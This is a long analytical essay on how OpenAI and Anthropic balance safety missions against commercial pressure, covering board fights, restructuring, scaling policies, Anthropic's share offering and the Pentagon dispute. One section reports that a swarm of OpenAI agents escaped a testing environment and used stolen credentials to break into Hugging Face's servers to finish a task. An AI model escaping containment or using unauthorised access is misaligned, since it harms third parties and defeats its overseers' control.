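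The board might have done better with more preparation. It gave employees a vague explanation and had not won over its largest investor or secured a lasting replacement for Altman. In a 2026 trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. If they had presented that evidence in 2023, some employees might have supported them.

Fried and Reiter count the episode as another case of guardians defeating their own mission, since Altman stayed and several safety-minded people left. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive, later founded rival companies. Neither company gave anyone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission.

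### Employees and partners with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI guarded its mission against shareholders, as most companies with a mission do, when the greater threat came from employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. It calls these people "superstakeholders". Like shareholders, they gain when the company becomes more valuable, but they can also stop it from working. An engineer who dislikes a decision can leave and take years of knowledge to a competitor, whereas a shareholder can sell their shares or sue.

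Shares also change how much risk an employee will accept. Suppose a plan has an even chance of tripling a company's value or destroying it. An employee who receives only a salary gains little if the plan succeeds and loses a job if it fails. An employee with $1 million of shares has an even chance of $3 million or nothing, which averages $1.5 million. Skilled AI researchers can also find another job quickly, so failure would hurt them less than most workers.

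OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. In February 2024 they could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors started to withdraw from deals to buy employees' shares, and considered valuing the company's shares at zero. Employees risked little by signing the letter, because Microsoft had offered them jobs.

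Microsoft was in a similar position because it had invested in OpenAI and also supplied its computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut the company off from its servers.

The article calls this account of the crisis speculative. Employees may have signed because they liked Altman, resented a decision that nobody had properly explained, or feared that their work would collapse. If recent recruits with few shares signed as readily as early employees with many, money was probably not the main reason. The board would have lost a confrontation with 700 employees whatever their motives, but their shares make them more likely to side with profit again in a future dispute.

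The article considers two ways to reduce this pressure. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety targets, but somebody would have to measure safety, and harm might appear long after the usual three-year period for such awards. The company could instead pay employees in cash raised by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it met its social goals. Few investors would want to buy those bonds, and an AI company needs a great deal of money.

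### How two states kept the charity in control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation with no limit on returns, and the charity would keep a "significant" but non-controlling stake. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the limit.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the charity's loss of control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in charge, and it completed the conversion that October. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

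| | Charity, 2015 | Subsidiary with capped returns, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | Directors who elect their own successors | The charity's directors | The Foundation, which appoints every director of the company |
| What investors can earn | No investors | Up to 100 times their investment | No limit |
| What power investors have over directors | None | None | Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation picks the replacements |
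| How directors must treat profit | The mission comes first | The mission comes first | They must ignore it on safety and security, and otherwise balance it with the mission and other people's interests |

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

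Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. The group had campaigned against the conversion and still considers it contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but it calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan. Earlier in 2025, the group had warned that the company's directors would lose their primary duty to the mission and AGI would no longer belong to the charity by default. The states restored that duty for decisions about safety and security.

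The Foundation is less independent of the company than the committee's powers suggest. At first, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, although within a year at least two had to serve only the Foundation. The company's compliance officer helps provide the annual training that the Foundation's directors must take on their duty to the mission. The Foundation can also give up the special shares that let it appoint the company's directors. It would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, so the state would have time to object.

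The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so when it dismissed Altman, but it failed, which supports Weissman's point. Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board. However, D'Angelo, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, is still a director.

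The conversion also changed the Foundation's financial interests. It owns 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft owns 27 per cent, and employees and other investors own 47 per cent. Under the old cap, the charity would have collected the surplus only after investors had made enormous returns. Now its stake gains value as the company grows, so its directors, like the trustees who control Hershey, can do more charitable work if the business earns more. That should reduce conflict with investors, but it also gives the directors a reason to see growth as part of the mission.

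OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission. In 2019 it dropped the phrase about being free from the need for financial returns. The mission then referred to "safe" AGI, but the 2025 version requires only that AGI benefit all of humanity. The company's charter lists the safe development of AI among the things it "may" support. Fried told Gioino that the change is not very consequential, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. The committee's powers do matter more than the word "safe", provided that its members use them.

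### Whether the new form protects moves towards profit

In *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026; abstract on LexBlog), Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that OpenAI used the public benefit corporation backwards. Delaware designed the form to protect directors who give up some of an ordinary company's profit for a public purpose. OpenAI's directors started with a duty to the mission, so the same law protects them if they give up some of the mission.

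Suppose OpenAI could earn $1 billion from a chatbot that is safe but wastes its users' time. When the charity's duties applied, directors who approved the chatbot would have had to argue that it served the mission, perhaps because the money would fund research. Directors can now count the $1 billion for investors as a reason in itself to approve it.

Goldblatt adds that Delaware law can excuse directors from personal liability for the decisions that most need policing at a mission-led company. There is also no benchmark for judging whether directors have correctly balanced a broad mission against profit.

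The rule on safety and security partly answers this argument, because it bars directors from considering profit when they decide such matters. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety questions, in which case the rule would apply widely. The rule also covers everything the committee does, so the committee can extend its reach. But a cautious committee could use this power to stop a profitable product, while a permissive one might not use it until an attorney general intervened.

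The old structure may also have been weaker in practice than Goldblatt's comparison implies. The charity's directors could already approve commercial products by saying that the income would support the mission, and the public could not sue them. The conversion made it easier to favour profit openly, but by then OpenAI had been selling products for years.

More worryingly, Goldblatt argues that commercial pressure may affect decisions that never come up for formal review. A manager might shorten safety tests from six weeks to five, and then to four, without the board voting on either change. A committee with the power to halt a release can do little about a risk that the hurried tests missed. Airlines have a similar problem when executives replace a distrusted aircraft while managers below them postpone inspections.

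Goldblatt thinks leaders' convictions matter more than corporate form, and cites OpenAI's apparent lack of resistance to the Pentagon in 2026. But he also thinks a good structure can make failures visible and give them consequences, which allows outsiders to respond. For example, OpenAI's status as a charity gave two attorneys general grounds to stop its first conversion plan, which they would not have had against an ordinary company.

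### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking a founding agreement and abandoning the charity's mission. He dropped that case in June and filed a similar one in August. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* recounts that a group of former employees submitted a brief through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, urging the court to take OpenAI's nonprofit obligations seriously. So people who have worked at OpenAI do not always side with profit, although these employees had already left.

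On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk, leaving the 2025 structure in place. The verdict did not establish that the conversion was good for the mission or that OpenAI puts safety first, because a claimant can lose for lack of an enforceable agreement or for suing too late, even if the defendant behaved badly. It also did not address whether OpenAI is keeping its promises to the two states. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out that the attorneys general can still take OpenAI to court over those promises.

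### The safety researchers who left

OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers is some of the best evidence for capture. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune magazine soon reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power.

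The promised computing power would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If the total had doubled every year, the original 20 per cent would have been 10 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. If the reports are correct, OpenAI failed to provide even this shrinking share. Safety research continued at the company after the team closed, but OpenAI had lost a group with its own leaders and a public claim on resources that worked on a problem with no immediate revenue.

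In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagree, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a security incident, and Korbak said talking to it was part of the job. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, said the three had put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

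OpenAI has not explained in detail what the researchers did wrong. If they revealed secrets unrelated to safety, the dismissals are weak evidence of the company's priorities. If they told an evaluator truths that embarrassed the company, the case for capture is much stronger, because an outside evaluator is useful only if employees can tell it things that managers would rather keep private. Either way, colleagues who do not know what they are allowed to share may now share less. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement.

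Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, describes how such a loss of influence can happen without anyone rejecting safety. Competition leaves less time for reviews and makes it harder for staff to challenge a launch, even though the company keeps its safety policies and committees. Frimpong compares OpenAI with Google, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports, which can show a common pattern but not how often safety staff lose an argument. Frimpong also expects safety staff's influence to rise and fall with public scrutiny, which fits OpenAI's decisions in 2026.

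### Stricter rules after a serious error

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for information they needed to complete a task. OpenAI then paused some training, and in August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which describes stronger monitoring and security as guiding how fast it would develop new models.

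These measures cost money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent more computing power, which OpenAI could otherwise use to train models or serve customers.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its next model, Astra, approached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A company that rewrites its rules as it reaches a limit may be tightening them in response to new evidence, or loosening them so that it can sell a product. The cost of monitoring suggests at least some tightening. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold: it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model that month, but with stronger safeguards that made the release more expensive.

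The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra later that month went further, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. But Gangwar notes that besides GPT-6 Astra, the company had launched two other models, Sol and Luna, in September. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for an improved model. OpenAI also lost at least some of the money and work it had put into GPT-6.1. The delay and lost investment were a sacrifice in a fast-moving market, but a much smaller one than giving up a generation of models.

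In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It also says, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company has an interest in emphasising its sacrifices and has not put a figure on the sales or customers it lost, but a pause and a withdrawn model are harder to fake than a new policy.

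OpenAI wants other developers to accept shared limits because a company that slows down alone can fall behind its rivals. If so, its present caution may depend on how far ahead those rivals are. The proposal itself requires little of OpenAI until others agree to it.

It is also unclear how much the Foundation contributed to any of these decisions. Saachi Jain, who explained why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, is a company executive, not a member of the Foundation's committee. Managers may have shelved the model because they expected the committee to object, or because they thought it was too unreliable to sell. The committee's power will be tested more severely if managers want to release a profitable model that the committee considers unsafe.

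### Which goal has given way so far

The mission required people who could slow OpenAI down or withhold a product even if investors lost money. The commercial goal required billions of dollars, frequent releases, and employees who could expect to profit from their shares. The charity's directors have always had the formal power to choose between the two goals, but since November 2023 they have known that employees and Microsoft can make some decisions impossible to carry out. The attorneys general limit how far the directors and managers can favour the commercial goal over the mission.

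Until 2026 OpenAI usually put commercial goals ahead of its mission. It removed the cap on returns, reinstated Altman and dissolved the Superalignment team, and it lost several senior people who cared about safety. The main exception was that the charity kept control of the company, because two states insisted on it. OpenAI gave safety somewhat more weight after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused training, spent more on monitoring and withdrew a model.

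This looks more like alternation between the two goals than full capture, with profit taking priority most of the time and state regulators setting a minimum. The pattern also resembles that of drug makers, which paid more attention to safety after a serious error but gradually lost interest. OpenAI has turned towards safety only once, and it dismissed the three researchers within weeks of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is little evidence of a lasting change.

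A year without a serious incident would show whether OpenAI still accepts delays when fewer people are watching. Selling shares to the public could also test the Foundation's control. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

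## Anthropic: a safety mission under investor and market pressure

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. It makes the Claude models and, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public, which raised a great deal of money and brought in many new owners with an interest in profit.

### Why a safety company sells AI

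Anthropic's case for running a business goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. The world is safer if some of the leading developers care a great deal about safety. They can study the most capable models, set an example for rivals and influence governments.
3. A company can stay among the leaders only by spending billions of dollars on computers.
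4. That money has to come from customers and investors, so the company must sell.

According to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the political part of this argument is that leading on AI earns a say in Washington policymaking.

Whether the argument works depends on how Anthropic affects its rivals. Suppose a careful company has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is the first to build very powerful AI, and a careless one has a 20 per cent chance. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 20 per cent. If a careful company joins and has an even chance of being first, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But another competitor may make everybody hurry. If that raises each company's risk by more than a third, the total rises above 20 per cent, and the careful company has increased the danger by joining.

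Nobody knows the real numbers, so the argument is hard to refute and can be used to excuse almost anything. A faster release, a cheaper subscription and a new investor all help Anthropic to keep up, so by this argument each is a step towards safety. The nonprofit lenders in Peru and Bolivia also treated income as a means to their mission, but they could at least count the poor people they served.

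If the argument is right, we should expect rivals to copy Anthropic's precautions, and Anthropic to use its influence to get stricter laws than the industry would otherwise accept. We should also expect Anthropic to give up some of its lead when safety requires it, because a lead that it can never give up is of little use to the mission.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are responsible for guarding the company's mission. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a class of stock, Class T, for the Trust alone after a funding round in 2023. Class T carries no share of the profits, but it lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of these directors was to grow in stages, depending partly on how much money Anthropic raised. Since February 2026 the Trust has had the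 right to fill four of the seven board seats, though one needs additional approval, Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

The Trust has five trustee positions. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people in office at the time of the share offering. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four became known for work in that field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks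 like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they receive advance notice of some important board decisions. If managers planned to release a model in two weeks and the trustees thought it was unsafe, the trustees couldn't forbid the release. They would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace enough directors and hope that the new ones acted in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, so on paper OpenAI has the stronger safeguard.

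The Trust is also hard for outsiders to enforce. Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead of particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its original terms allow enforcement by Anthropic and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. Both have more reason to sue trustees who hold back the business than trustees who are too lenient with it. Because OpenAI began as a charity, two state attorneys general had the power to act for the public, but Anthropic was never a charity.

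As a failsafe, a large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The sceptical essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised public descriptions of the Trust for leaving its terms unclear. Fried and Reiter see the failsafe as a strength, and Fortune (2026) reports that it is a main reason they prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's. Both views can be right, because trustees who know that stockholders can end their power are less likely to start a crisis, whether it is pointless or necessary.

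### What the share offering changed

The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, according to a closing notice from Anthropic (2026), which brought the total to about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

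Anthropic now has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9 per cent of the general vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
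| T | The Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The Trust therefore kept its majority on the board, and the founders gained control of nearly everything else that stockholders decide, including the other three seats. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their Class F share follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

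This protects the mission well against the kind of takeover in Hart and Zingales's model. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four directors.

It protects the mission less well against the people who run Anthropic. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees at OpenAI defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's employees could help overrule the Trust by voting. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes their special stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who joined for the mission might use such a vote to defend it. But many will also own ordinary shares, and would lose money if the Trust slowed the company down.

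The founders have a similar conflict. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. A safety decision that cut the share price by a tenth would then cost each founder $400 million. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each, into a fund for the public benefit. The fund gains when the business does well, as does the school that Hershey's trustees support.

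Suppliers have no votes, but Anthropic's contracts with them also put it under pressure. It owes about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Revenue was growing quickly, but Anthropic can meet its commitments only if the growth continues. For now, the $117 billion alone would cover about 20 months of payments at the first year's rate, so Anthropic can afford a delay more easily today than it will once it has spent the money.

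### What investors learned about mission and profit

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, states that the company has to balance investors' returns against the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It does not specify how much of one goal the company would give up for the other.

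Anthropic's directors are therefore allowed to count lost profit as a reason against a precaution, while OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do so when deciding on safety and security.

Anthropic was frank that its new investors would have little power. Lichtenberg quotes its warning that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The filing has more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound more like a normal business. In his reading, the filing also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too. That resembles OpenAI's position that developers should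 accept shared limits.

Outside experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter to explain what the public benefit corporation form allows. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public as well.

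Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. This is a good test for the public too, because a company can easily give its safety staff a veto while sales are growing. Whether they keep it would matter most when a rival had the better model.

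### The promise to pause

Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set up a series of AI Safety Levels. A model moved up a level and needed stronger safeguards as it became capable of more dangerous things, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. The original policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

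This was a minimum safety threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year, which supports the claim that a leading company can set an example.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times:

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Matched specific capabilities to specific safeguards, and allowed up to six months instead of three between some tests | More exact about thresholds, looser about testing |
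| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring security at the third level to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause, and added regular risk reports, outside reviews and a safety roadmap | Looser about what Anthropic must do, more exact about what it must publish |

Anthropic made the second change about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the third level of safeguards. The change may have been justified, since few companies can stop a skilled employee who already has access. But the timing counts against it, because it is hard to hold a company to its standards if it adjusts them just before it has to meet them.

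Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the third version the policy's most significant update yet. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to keep risk at an acceptable level or stop. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix covers its commitments in relation to competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If a rival catches up, the first condition may therefore no longer hold, however dangerous Anthropic's own model is.

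Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. This reasoning fits the earlier example, in which the risk of disaster was 15 per cent with the careful company in the race but would rise to 20 per cent if it paused alone, because a careless company would win. But a pause might persuade rivals or governments to act. If a joint pause would cut the risk to 5 per cent, the careful company should pause whenever it has more than a one in three chance of bringing one about.

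Anthropic's reasoning is therefore coherent, but it depends on having little hope of persuading anyone else. Any company that considers itself the careful one could also reason this way. If OpenAI did so, with Anthropic as the careless rival, neither company would ever stop first.

Critics were angry partly because they thought Anthropic had promised more. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

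*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a first-person defence of the revision. It argues that people should judge a change on its merits, because a culture that punishes every revision makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. Its writer would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if changing it was going to be so hard.

This is a fair point about rules that turn out to be badly designed, such as a test that measures the wrong thing. It is less convincing about a promise to stop, which is valuable only if the company keeps it when stopping becomes expensive. It was also foreseeable that competition would make the company want to break the promise, as Anthropic's founders had started it because they expected a race.

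The new reports may still do some good, because ignoring a danger is more embarrassing if Anthropic has to describe it in public and let outsiders review its reasoning. But the company still makes the decision. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, which keeps the same main sections as version 3.0.

### Releases that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue when no rule required it to. It had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared starting an AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company. Anthropic released Claude the following March. It may have lost much of the consumer market by waiting, and the delay did not prevent the race.

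In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could fix their software first. The restriction was real, but it cost Anthropic less than it might have, because the selected organisations included large customers and the decision advertised how capable the model was.

Anthropic also risked losing a large customer when it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. These decisions are evidence against the view that Anthropic always puts profit first, as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is for OpenAI. Both cases call for caution, because the companies chose which sacrifices to publicise and neither has shown how much money it lost.

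### The draft AI bill

In October 2026 the news site Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In the company's founding argument, influence over the law is one of the benefits that are supposed to justify building and selling powerful AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as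 long as the payment did not depend on the results.

The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators find that a model could help a terrorist group make a weapon that would kill 10,000 people, but the group would need two years to build it. That is 200 times the threshold for deaths, yet a court might decide that the harm was not imminent. By the time the harm became imminent, thousands of people might already have used the model.

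The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger rules later. Hashim thought the draft read as if Anthropic's business interests had won.

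Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He said the company's newest ideas, on slowing the pace of development, were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators treat a company's draft as what it is asking for, and that compromises would start from there.

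Mowshowitz's reply is more convincing. A weak bill might be worth proposing if Congress would pass nothing better, but members of both parties had already proposed a stronger one. Still, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, in 2025, and the draft borrowed some of that law's language. The draft is one piece of evidence that the company's influence now favours its business. The company's position when Congress votes will be better evidence.

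### A compromise that depends on the founders

Anthropic's safety mission required it to be ready to delay models and to ask for laws that would restrict it, while its business required it to keep up with OpenAI and Google and pay for enormous amounts of computing. The founders and other managers chose between these demands, under a board that the Trust has only recently been able to control. There is no public sign that the trustees have ever overruled management.

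Anthropic has compromised on safety mainly in the rules it sets or proposes. It dropped its promise to pause and has not restored it, although it now has to publish more about the risks it takes. It also proposed a bill with narrow grounds for stopping a model. In some individual decisions, such as the delay in 2022 and the limits on Mythos Preview, it has put safety ahead of revenue.

This is a compromise rather than capture, because safety can still cost the company money. But Anthropic has moved from limits it set in advance to the judgement of its leaders, who control most of the votes. OpenAI has moved partly the other way. Its leaders put profit first for longer, but two states have since imposed rules that its managers can't rewrite alone. If Anthropic's founders keep their convictions, its mission may do better than OpenAI's. If they lose those convictions or leave, much will depend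 on whether the trustees are willing to use a power they have so far used only to choose directors.

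## The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of AI

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose, which was probably the greatest commercial risk it had taken for its mission. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, responded by trying to cut the company off from the federal government and from every business that works with the military. By then Anthropic had accepted most of what the military wanted.

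### From Google's protest to Anthropic's contract

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its AI principles. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. Google had made the promise when the military bought little commercial AI, and dropped it as that market grew. One would expect this if Google was willing to keep the promise only while it cost little revenue, though its executives may have sincerely changed their minds.

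Anthropic never made a comparable promise. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the military terms were less restrictive than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won similar contracts that summer.

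Anthropic could not enforce the two prohibitions, because it could neither see nor block what the military asked Claude to do. The prohibitions also seem to have done the company little harm at first. While they were in effect, officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance.

### The deadline in February 2026

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

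Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exception. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Mass surveillance was a problem because AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) points out that the Pentagon can already collect people's social media posts and concealed-carry permits. If an analyst needed a day to turn one person's records into a profile, a million profiles would take about 4,000 working years. The labour required protects most people's privacy, and AI could remove that protection without any change in the law.

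The objection to autonomous weapons should weaken as Claude becomes more reliable, but the objection to surveillance should become stronger.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

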